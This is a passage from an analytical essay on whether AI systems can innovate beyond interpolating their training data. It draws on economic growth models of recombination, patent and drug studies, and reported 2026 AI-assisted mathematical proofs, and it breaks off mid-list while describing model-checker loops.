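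Rare events are hard to cover. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about twice in Waymo's 20 million. A simulator can stage it thousands of times, but only if someone has thought of it and the simulation gets the details right. Krishnan compares fixing such failures with more training to "whack-a-mole", but he also observes that training language models with live tools and meaningful rewards brings what they learn closer to what their developers intended.

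Covering a task is therefore most profitable when many people need it done and conditions change slowly, as with driving, bookkeeping and common medical questions. A procedure that one firm carries out ten times a year may never repay the cost of building an environment for it, even though the firm's staff find it easy. Premise 2, that interpolation covers the tasks that matter, is partly an economic claim, because developers could cover many of the uncovered tasks but have no financial reason to.

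### What an interpolated compiler is worth

Programming has perhaps the densest coverage of any field, and one test case is a compiler that Anthropic had Claude write in early 2026. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run. Claude wrote this one in Rust to compile C, and Anthropic presented it as a clean-room design, meaning one produced without access to the source code of existing compilers.

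Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who helped develop early language models, rejected that description in a podcast interview released in March 2026. Claude had no access to compiler code while it worked, but its training data contained many copies of LLVM, the widely used compiler toolkit that Chris Lattner created. Howard called the result "an interpolation between parts of the training data", namely compilers and programs in Rust. As evidence, he reported that Claude's compiler shared a design choice with LLVM that no other compiler had made and that Lattner now regards as a mistake.

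The shared mistake is good evidence that at least part of the design came from LLVM, but weaker evidence about the rest, since human compiler writers also borrow from published designs. Rust also has strict rules about how a program handles memory, so a design from another language can't be copied line by line. The compiler clearly counts as interpolation in the wide sense, but it counts in the narrow sense only if versions of the same program in two languages are close together.

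Even if Howard is entirely right, the ability to make the compiler is worth much more than the compiler itself, which is worth little because anyone can already download Lattner's for free. Companies pay programmers to move old software into newer languages, adapt a known design to a new chip, or connect two well-documented systems. All of these tasks lie between existing examples, and customers have no reason to care whether the result is original if it works. Copying does carry a risk, because programs that inherit the same mistake will fail together.

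A C compiler is also unusually easy to check because the language has a written standard and anyone can compare the new compiler's output with that of an established one. A company replacing a twenty-year-old billing system may have neither a specification nor a second system for comparison. The case is therefore stronger evidence about well-documented software than about software in general.

Howard's own work shows where dense coverage ends. Language models write about 90% of Howard's new code, yet Howard reports being not much more productive, because typing was never the slow part. When a model is asked to design something that people have not designed many times before, it offers a design for something that only looks similar, which can be a disaster when the aim is to move away from that similar design. This is one researcher's experience of unusually novel work, and sparse training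 data may not be the only cause. A model can also fail because it lacks facts about the project that only the researcher knows, and better instructions could supply those.

### When answers cost almost nothing

Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, models an economy in which everyone can consult such a system. In the simplest version, a chatbot is a store of already published answers. People consult it when they don't know an answer but expect that one has been published. Doctors therefore use it for legal questions and lawyers for medical ones. It should be popular with programmers who use Python, and much less so with those who maintain a company's private software.

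A second version allows for interpolation. Each question is a list of yes-or-no features, and each feature either adds a fixed but unknown amount to the answer or subtracts it. The expected squared error on a new question is proportional to its squared distance from the space that earlier questions span. With 30 features there are about a billion possible questions, but 30 independent examples are enough to answer all of them exactly. In a random walk, by contrast, no finite number of examples removes all the error. Coverage therefore takes far fewer examples when answers are sums of separate parts. That case already leads towards recombination, because it works by adding up known parts in new combinations.

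Cunningham's economic predictions follow from the idea that people earn different wages partly because they know different things. A chatbot narrows these differences in knowledge. In standard models of trade, this works like poorer countries catching up with richer ones: average consumption rises, the best-paid lose some of their advantage, and people trade less because they can do more for themselves. Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts what people buy and sell, so it may fall while people become better off.

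A tenant who once paid a lawyer $300 to explain a lease can now ask a chatbot. The tenant still gets the explanation, but the $300 fee disappears from GDP. GDP may recover if the tenant spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other paid work. For it to fall overall, much of the work people used to sell has to become unpaid work at home. Cunningham's partly unfinished note derives this from the trade models and does not estimate the size of the effect.

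So far, there is little sign that it is the main effect. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, at first found no trace of AI in the aggregate figures, but by March 2026 it cited a large upward revision as a sign of gains. Productivity is output per hour of paid work, so it could rise even if total output fell. The figures also reflect AI that does tasks outright, which a model of question-answering mostly leaves out.

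Even if Cunningham is right about GDP, shared knowledge could matter a great deal to people who cannot now afford a doctor or a lawyer. But unless somebody adds to that knowledge, this kind of coverage produces a single rise in living standards, perhaps a large one, that ends once everyone has caught up.

### Gaps that users cannot see

All these gains depend on people knowing when to trust an answer. The known points in the worked example were evenly spaced, but real training data are not. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates the effect of uneven spacing with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a random question is more likely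 to fall into a wide gap between known points than a narrow one.

If known points lie at random along the line, the gap around a typical question is twice the average gap. With *q* = 1 and an average gap of 1, someone who relies on every answer gets an average payoff of 2/3, compared with 5/6 when the points are evenly spaced. Doubling the number of points halves the error but leaves the coverage just as uneven, which may be why users of steadily improving systems still run into surprising failures.

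Knowing where a system's gaps are can be as valuable as filling them. When the average gap is 3, a person who relies on every answer loses as much from the bad ones as they gain from the good ones. If they could see how uncertain each answer was and ignore the most uncertain, they would still get about a third of the maximum benefit. But people have to learn from experience where a system is reliable, and Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks vary in many ways.

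*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from late 2026, measured this kind of unevenness using 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeated try, the average for those five fell to 86%, ranging from about 80% to 92%. They could solve every group when given four tries, so their failures came from inconsistency.

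The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It was built from questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries, with a preference for failures that people would find absurd. It doesn't show that thin training data caused the errors, either. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text, which might reflect how models process images. The weakness may also be temporary, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the preceding six months.

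Still, the result shows a limit on what dense coverage can deliver today. If a model answers one in seven groups of easy questions inconsistently, a person who glances at each answer loses little, because the mistakes are obvious. But in an automated process where nobody checks the answers, these mistakes can go uncaught. The section on routine labour discusses the effects of such unreliable steps.

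## Recombination: new products from known parts

Recombination makes something new by joining known parts, so it needs only those parts and not, as narrow interpolation does, an example close to every new case. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who thought of lighting homes from an electrical network by combining the electric light with existing gas networks. Both parts were familiar, though nothing quite like the result existed. If most inventions are like this, a system that interpolates only in the wide sense already has the materials for most of what inventors produce. Whether it could turn them into rapid growth depends on how many resources it takes to find the good combinations.

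### Crossing ideas like plants

Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties, keeps the useful offspring and then crosses those as well. With *A* ideas, there are *A*(*A* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Researchers have already tried last year's pairs, so the number of new ones this year is

*H* = *A*ₜ(*A*ₜ − 1)/2 − *A*ₜ₋₁(*A*ₜ₋₁ − 1)/2.

If a fraction π of these pairs produces a useful idea, the stock grows by Δ*A* = π*H*.

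Suppose a breeding station had 20 varieties last year and has 30 now. The number of possible pairs has risen from 190 to 435, so 245 are new. If the station crosses only the new pairs each year, and one cross in ten produces a new variety, it will have about 55 varieties next year, 157 the year after and over 1,200 the year after that. The annual growth rate rises from 82% to 188% to 686%.

Testing costs money, however, and this changes the result. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, sets out Weitzman's full equation, in which the success rate depends on the resources *J* spent per pair:

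Δ*A* = *H* × π(*J*/*H*).

With no money there are no successes, and each extra dollar per pair helps less than the one before. As pairs multiply, the budget for each becomes tiny. Close to zero the curve π is almost a straight line with slope π′(0), so

Δ*A* ≈ *H* × π′(0) × *J*/*H* = π′(0) × *J*.

Once possible combinations are plentiful, the number of new ideas depends only on how much society spends on testing them and how many successes a dollar buys. If society spends a constant share of its output on testing, growth settles at a constant rate. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since they can generate far more than they can process.

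AI could therefore add a lot by making testing cheaper, but nothing by only suggesting more combinations. Suppose that output is *K*^(1/3)*A*^(2/3), where *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and that fixed shares of output pay for new capital and for testing. Long-run growth is then proportional to the two-thirds power of the number of ideas a dollar buys. If ideas became ten times cheaper, growth would rise by a factor of 4.6, from 2% a year to about 9%. But if half the cost of each idea went on field trials that AI could not speed up, the cost of an idea could fall by half at most, and growth would reach only 3.2%. Premise 3, that the tasks AI can't do will not hold back the rest, matters as much within research as in the wider economy.

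Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found it disappointing that the vast number of combinations hardly matters in Weitzman's result, and built a model in which it does. Researchers test recipes from a cookbook of all 2^*N* combinations of *N* ingredients, and the economy uses only the best one they find. Most recipes are bad; when the economist Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". If outstanding recipes are rare enough, as they are under many standard probability distributions, the best one found improves only with the logarithm of the number tested. In the simplest case, going from 20 ingredients to 40 takes a million times as many tests and doubles the quality of the best recipe.

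This is discouraging for brute-force search. Testing a thousand times as many recipes would be equivalent to adding ten ingredients, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. If researchers had already covered 100 ingredients, an AI that did this would improve the best recipe by 10%, a one-time gain. The gain would be much larger if outstanding recipes were less rare. Jones favours the version in which they are rarer because it requires an ever-growing flow of small improvements, which fits the substantial rise in yearly patents and scientific publications.

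### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that inventors work by combining existing technologies. It analyses US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes, including one for measuring and testing devices that use superconductors at temperatures above 30 kelvin. The paper treats each patent as a set of codes and checks whether an earlier patent had the same set.

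In the study, 77% of patents had at least two technology codes. Nearly half had only one in the nineteenth century, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an old one, a ratio that held for almost two hundred years. New codes have become rare. The number of codes grew along with the number of patents until about 1870, but its growth slowed sharply after it reached roughly 150,000, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept increasing.

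Inventors have far more combinations available than they could ever try. With 161,000 codes, there are 161,000 × 160,999 / 2, or about 13 billion, pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁴ triples. Someone who considered one combination every second would need about 410 years for the pairs and 22 million years for the triples. Most would be worthless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues imagine. Inventors also return to some combinations far more often than they would if they searched at random.

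Jones cites a separate study in which the share of US patents based on a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades. The two studies show different trends, but in both, new combinations make up most of modern invention. The codes may understate how much inventors rely on known parts, since they cover only what is new in a patent. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent, for instance, covered a way of controlling a flying machine, not the whole aeroplane. However, Youn and colleagues had no measure of quality, so a trivial patent counts as much as an important one.

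### Better guesses about what to combine

When most combinations are worthless, it pays to guess well before testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put this ability into a model of economic growth. The world has *A* ideas, and each researcher can draw on *A*^φ of them, where φ is between zero and one. As knowledge grows, each person therefore commands a smaller share of it. The ideas within one researcher's reach allow *Z* = 2^(*A*^φ) combinations, and the researcher's discoveries per period are

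β(*Z*^θ − 1)/θ.

Here β is general productivity, and θ measures how well discovery keeps up as the number of combinations explodes. When θ is zero, the formula reduces to β ln *Z*, which is proportional to the number of ideas the researcher can draw on. Better prediction raises θ, and with β set to 1 the effect is dramatic:

| θ | Discoveries with 20 ideas in reach | Discoveries with 40 ideas in reach |
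|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 1,275 |

Doubling the ideas within reach doubles discoveries when θ is zero, but multiplies them by 17 when θ is 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues give Atomwise as one example of a technology that could raise θ. It predicts which molecules might make safe and effective drugs, so that chemists can test those first.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ eventually falls back to zero, because the number of combinations becomes too large for any method of prediction. Under this assumption, a new AI speeds up growth for a while and leaves the world with more knowledge, but growth then returns to its old rate. If θ instead stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. They chose the first assumption partly because unlimited acceleration would make any reasonable growth model break down. That is a sensible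 reason for a modeller, but it isn't evidence about AI, so the model cannot settle whether recombination leads to explosive growth. Settling that would require measuring how quickly predictions get worse as the number of parts increases.

AI can also raise φ by helping researchers find and use knowledge from outside their own fields. A higher φ raises growth permanently, because long-run growth in the model is λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is population growth and λ reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. With *n* at 1% and no duplication, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles growth from 2% to 4% a year. A language model trained on the literature of every field seems well suited to finding such knowledge, even if it never produces a new concept. But 4% is well short of explosive growth, which would require φ close to 1.

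### Near and distant combinations

A firm that can find distant combinations may still have no reason to pursue them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. In the model, distant combinations succeed less often, but add more knowledge and earn more when they succeed. Each successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it.

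In this model, AI performs a share of the research tasks. This makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to try more distant combinations. But AI also helps their rivals and draws new firms into research, so monopolies end sooner. Monopolies based on distant combinations are particularly vulnerable because each success opens up a new area for rivals to explore, as the first applications of physics to financial markets did. In the main simulation, firms chose increasingly distant combinations until AI performed about 80% of research tasks, then shifted back towards nearer ones. Knowledge growth continued to speed up even after that shift because innovations came more often.

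Bazzichi and colleagues chose the numbers in these simulations for illustration rather than estimating them from data. With different numbers, distance peaked when AI did only 25% of the tasks, and knowledge growth peaked at about 70%. If distant successes gave rivals no extra opportunities, there would be no retreat. Gans's model had the opposite pattern, with moderately capable AI making research less adventurous and very capable AI making it more so. Gans's result depends on which gaps a tool can fill, while Bazzichi and colleagues' result depends on competition. Neither shows which effect would be stronger in practice.

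If research became more incremental as firms adopted AI, that would not necessarily mean that AI can't make distant connections. In the simulations, AI gets steadily better at making them, but firms still retreat to nearer projects because distant successes stop being profitable. This retreat is also bad for society. With the number of research firms held fixed, Bazzichi and colleagues find that firms choose projects too close to existing knowledge whenever a typical discovery adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge, which is true of any ordinary discovery. Public funding for more ambitious projects could therefore matter as much as better AI.

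### How small is a part?

One objection to the patent evidence is that anything looks like a combination if the parts are small enough. Every English novel rearranges 26 letters, but knowing the alphabet is not enough to write *Middlemarch*. Technologies also have no obvious smallest part. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) points out that their parts are themselves technologies with parts of their own, in as many as five or six layers. A jet engine contains a compressor, which contains a system for adjusting the angle of its vanes, which has its own components. Whether an engine with a new compressor contains a new part or only a new arrangement of old ones therefore depends on which layer is counted.

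Patent codes have the same problem. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, looks like a rich combination when judged by its 24 codes, but more like a variation within one field when judged by class, because 20 of those codes belong to a single class. The dates can also be misleading, because examiners apply each new code to every earlier patent that fits. A technology they recognised only in 1960 may therefore appear in the data from 1880, which could account for some of the apparent shortage of new parts in later decades.

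One remedy is to use parts that the field already recognizes, and to fix them before counting. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, did this for patented anti-allergy drugs, using functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. Standard software can identify them in any small-molecule drug. From 1990 to 2010, 79% of new drugs combined groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% introduced a new group. At least for this kind of drug, recombination still dominates when the researcher does not choose the size of the parts.

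The result also gives specific content to a broad claim that often lacks it. A system with up-to-date knowledge of earlier drugs would have had every functional group it needed for about four in five of the new ones. Designing those drugs would still have required much more, but not the invention of new functional groups.

### What the rare new parts are worth

The few inventions that need something new may be the ones that matter most. Arthur calls a technology "radically novel" only if it achieves its purpose through a new principle, meaning a new idea of how to use some effect. In the 1930s, people detected approaching aircraft by listening for their engines. Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes, and no rearrangement of listening equipment would have produced it.

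However, a principle that is new to a particular purpose may already be known. Physicists had known since the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, and radar applied this effect to a known need, which makes it recombination in the wide sense. Inventions that begin with a newly discovered effect are the difficult cases for a purely interpolating system. The laser printer combined a laser with a photocopier's drum, but no combination of copiers and computers would have produced the laser.

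Arthur also warns against equating novelty with economic value. By Arthur's definition, James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser but no new principle. It still mattered more economically than many pure inventions.

In Teng's data on drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new functional group produced a larger stock-market response when patented, and later patents cited them more often. Each new part was therefore worth more than a typical recombination. But in a growth model fitted to the same market, removing recombination cut growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run, as new groups became harder to find. Subsidies for recombination raised growth permanently, while subsidies for new groups raised it only temporarily. The growth results come from a model of one small market, and they count firms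 borrowing groups that other firms pioneered as recombination.

Teng did not test the opposite case, in which recombination continues but nobody finds new parts. Weitzman's model comes closer, since every successful combination becomes an ingredient for later ones and the supply never runs out. This assumes that a combination can do everything a new part could, and the laser is a reason to doubt that. But even if AI could only interpolate, human physicists and chemists could keep discovering new effects for it to combine. The pace of this kind of growth might then depend on how quickly they discover them.

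### Choosing well

Teng quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that to create "consists precisely in not making useless combinations". A critic can accept all the patent figures and still argue that the creative part is choosing which combinations to make, and that the training data does not contain the judgement this requires.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million scientific papers and judged how unusual each one was by the pairs of journals in its reference list. The papers with the highest impact were mostly very conventional but included a few unusual pairings. Such papers were twice as likely to be highly cited, although citations measure attention as well as merit. A later chapter, *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, reports that the typical pairing was rarer than chance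 would predict in fewer than 4% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s. A model that imitates the average paper would easily learn the conventional pairings but would have fewer examples of the unusual ones to learn from.

Unusual choices are also risky. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, found that inventors who experiment with new components or combinations produce less useful inventions on average, but their results vary more and include both failures and breakthroughs. A system that always picks the combination with the best expected result would therefore tend to avoid the ones that lead to breakthroughs. That tendency is easy to correct if failures do little harm. Variability is an advantage when only the best recipe counts, as in Jones's cookbook, and software can be set to take risks that could end a young scientist's career.

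How well data can predict which combinations are good depends on how the parts interact. If each part adds a fixed amount to the value of the whole, as in Cunningham's model of chatbots, a few well-chosen examples are enough to predict the value of every other combination. Agrawal and colleagues describe the opposite case as a "rugged landscape", in which the effect of each part depends on many of the others. Changing one part can then ruin a good combination, so even very similar examples are little help in predicting how a new combination will perform, and someone has to test it. Most real problems are somewhere in between, and deep learning is useful because it can find patterns in interactions too complicated for people to work out.

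Written records contain some of the judgement critics have in mind, since engineers and scientists often explain why they rejected an approach. But journals and patent offices mostly record what worked, so models are trained on far fewer failures than researchers encounter. Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies of drug companies in which AI helped most when the firm's own specialists knew enough to discard false leads. A reliable checker, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can also rule out some false leads, and the next section looks at discoveries that depended on one.

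A good choice is only the start of an invention. Arthur describes a chain of problems in which each solution creates the next. A jet engine compresses air, but the compressed air can surge backwards, so the engine needs a system to release the pressure. The turbine blades run so hot that they need cooling, and the cooling system needs parts of its own. Patent codes record none of this work. A system can also have all the parts and still be unable to assemble them, as shown by the models that failed in unfamiliar programming languages despite having the manuals. A programming agent can often work through such a chain quickly because rerunning a program takes almost no time or money, whereas an engine builder has to make each new part and try it on a test stand.

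## Whether AI's scientific discoveries go beyond recombination

Language models contain more existing knowledge than any inventor could learn, yet for years they seemed to discover nothing with it. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice two things that cause the same symptom, and see a cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok quotes the question in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He had once quipped that models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but he later found this less clear, and noted that Patel had heard no good answers.

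### Explanations for the missing discoveries

Some critics thought the puzzle confirmed what they already believed. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, wrote that models are "bound by their interpolation abilities" and can solve a new problem only if its structure is familiar. Other critics tried to identify what the models were missing.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen pointed to two differences between models and human researchers. A model's weights are frozen after training, so it cannot learn from its own work, and Branwen knew of no person with comparable amnesia who had produced a major novelty. A model also does nothing between requests, whereas people go on connecting old memories while they rest or daydream. To imitate this, Branwen sketched a system in which a program draws two facts at random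 from a store, one model looks for a connection between them, and another scores the result. The system adds good connections to the store, where they can be combined again, like the offspring in Weitzman's plant-breeding model. Because most pairs yield nothing useful, Branwen guessed that such a system might cost up to 20 times as much to run, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

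Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought AI models lacked something more fundamental. In a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, he recalled being an excellent student but then a mediocre researcher, because research rewards people who ask questions that nobody else has thought of. He thought models resembled the excellent student, and described their work as "manifold filling", meaning that they filled gaps between things people already knew.

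The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that models are limited because they start from data, whereas discoveries often begin with a theory that the existing data count against. In 1900, most of the evidence on powered flight came from failures, so a model trained on it would have advised the Wright brothers to give up. The brothers had a theory of which problems they needed to solve, and they used it to decide what new data to collect. Benson-Tilsen argued that models use ideas but do not originate them, because the training data contain finished ideas but not most of the thinking that produced them.

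These explanations lead to different expectations. If models lacked only idle time to search, then giving an existing model a definite question and a few hours might produce a discovery. If models could not originate ideas, the famous open problems that seemed to require new ideas should have remained unsolved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has since solved many of those problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, and in October it released hundreds of results in one day. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts that OpenAI tried a general-purpose model on about 4,000 open problems, with roughly three hours of computing for each, and that it solved 372. Nothing in that procedure resembles daydreaming. Tabarrok's quip was closer to the truth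 than it had seemed, at least for questions that people already knew how to ask.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting.

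Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* is at most *D*/*m*. The method uses derivatives to show how many times each zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge instead used a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument.

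Alpöge supplied the starting point and the main substitution, but credits Claude with crucial steps and admits to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude worked out. By contrast, Anthropic describes Claude's earlier result on the same function as an unintended by-product of asking for a proof of the hypothesis itself. Two staff mathematicians examined that work afterwards, and the company presented it as an extension of other mathematicians' ideas.

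Mathematicians are still unsure whether the proof contains new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had "toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thought the new proof had "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. Many mathematicians had assumed that a proof would need a new theory, and they now wonder whether existing tools could do more than they realized.

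The form of the proof has made this hard to settle. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Alpöge withheld a written version of more than 250,000 pages as unreadable. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports independent checks of a later version with 76,000 lines. That version is less than a two-hundredth as long, so it should be far easier to search for new ideas.

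Even solving a major mathematical problem might not show whether an AI had invented something or recombined existing ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Of these, only a new type of mathematics would go beyond interpolation in the wide sense, which includes connecting existing areas.

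### Results whose methods experts have described

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which calculations have shortcuts. For a grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, both add up one product for every way of picking a number from each row without using a column twice, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a 30 × 30 grid in about 18,000 steps, even though the full sum has about 2.7 × 10³² products. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

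Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some positive constant *c* and large enough *n*. A polynomial such as *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*). The ratio of the first exponent to the second is *c*(log *n*)^(1/3)/*k*, which grows without limit, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every polynomial.

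An internal version of Claude produced this proof, and kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that the 70-page paper lists Claude as its only author. People had supplied the question and decades of earlier mathematics, but there was no equivalent of Alpöge's substitution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) and an earlier post, Lance Fortnow traces the proof's main parts to existing work. The proof adapts Volker Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum" and divides the problem into two cases. It handles one with an argument about rank, the number of rows of a grid that are independent of one another, and the other by diagonalisation, an old technique for building an object that differs from every item on a list.

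So the proof looks like recombination, but not of the most obvious parts. A long-running research programme had proposed to attack the problem with algebraic geometry, and Claude's proof uses almost none. A system that only repeated the best-documented approach would have relied on algebraic geometry.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by contrast, infers that AI is creating new general tools, because several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids with any number of dimensions. That may be right, but Strassen's theory was already a theory of tensors, so the framework could equally be an old tool that nobody had developed this far.

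Specialists have also studied a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from OpenAI's October release. The conjecture says that certain systems of equations are hard to solve even approximately, and Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. On the night of the release, in messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". Three weeks later, after working through the proof with colleagues, Moshkovitz announced a lecture that described the same innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool of the field, but Moshkovitz still regarded the construction as new.

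An AI's construction may often look alien at first and less so once people understand it, because understanding it largely consists of relating it to things they already know. If so, early reports will overstate how new the concepts are, and later explanations may understate it.

The clearest case of recombination is the proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis that limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems with large random inputs. According to 72news.ru (2026), which relays a report in *New Scientist*, a team at the startup Physical Superintelligence used Claude Fable 5.2 to look for a proof and prepared a full version from its output. Four researchers at Stanford then expanded and explained the proof, which they said combined known ideas in an entirely new and more complicated way. Ambainis had given up hope of solving the problem himself, and another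 specialist, Shachar Lovett, said the work gave mathematicians techniques they could reuse.

### Class groups and elliptic curves

The other two results provide less evidence about new concepts. On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistics of objects called class groups. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorization. Radar Digital (2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. How much the proof reveals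 about the agents depends on what Pagano's guidance was, since choosing a promising case would be a much larger contribution than correcting notation.

The last discovery was the origin of the "seed" numbers behind widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a way of protecting data. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. Because an agency employee remembered a joke phrase, searchers had tried to reconstruct the seeds from one. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that a Claude model had found the source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

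No new concept was necessary here, since programmers have long used clock times to start random number generators. People supplied the question, the published seeds and a false lead. The case is useful because the answer was easy to recognise. Each seed is 160 binary digits long, so a wrong guess has almost no chance of matching by accident. If the clock counts whole seconds, a computer can also quickly try every starting value in a year, since there are only about 31.5 million.

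The case is also slight evidence against Felin and Holweg's argument, because the model's answer departed from the best-known story in its data. But a simple test could show that this story was wrong, whereas the Wright brothers had to build a wind tunnel to run their test.

### A sceptical forecast

In March 2025, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, a list of predictions, on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. Ruthenis also predicted that training models by graded practice would help in fields where answers are easy to verify, but that the gains would not carry over much to other fields. Ruthenis was unsure whether much longer chains of reasoning would lead to machines "solving" mathematics, but expected that they would not.

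Ruthenis did not define what it would mean for mathematics to be solved, and on a strict reading it has not been. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems in October, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. Fortnow thinks it is far out of reach, and compares using language models on it to having many cavemen work together to get to the moon. In November, according to Root.cz, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away. Still, someone who doubted in 2025 that longer reasoning would be enough for mathematics can hardly have expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled within two years.

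Ruthenis's prediction about other fields has held up better than the one about mathematics, which has been tested most directly and was wrong. The best models of late 2026 prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, yet on Google's exam they still answered some easy questions about pictures inconsistently. One would expect this unevenness if practice helped most where answers are easy to check. But Ruthenis also warned that if mathematics were solved, the consequences would be hard to estimate and the other predictions might fail too.

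### How a checker extends the training data

One method behind such results makes it harder to say what interpolation is. It consists of four steps, repeated many times:

1. A model proposes candidate answers, or variations on a problem.
2. A checker accepts or rejects each one.
3. A program keeps the candidates that pass.
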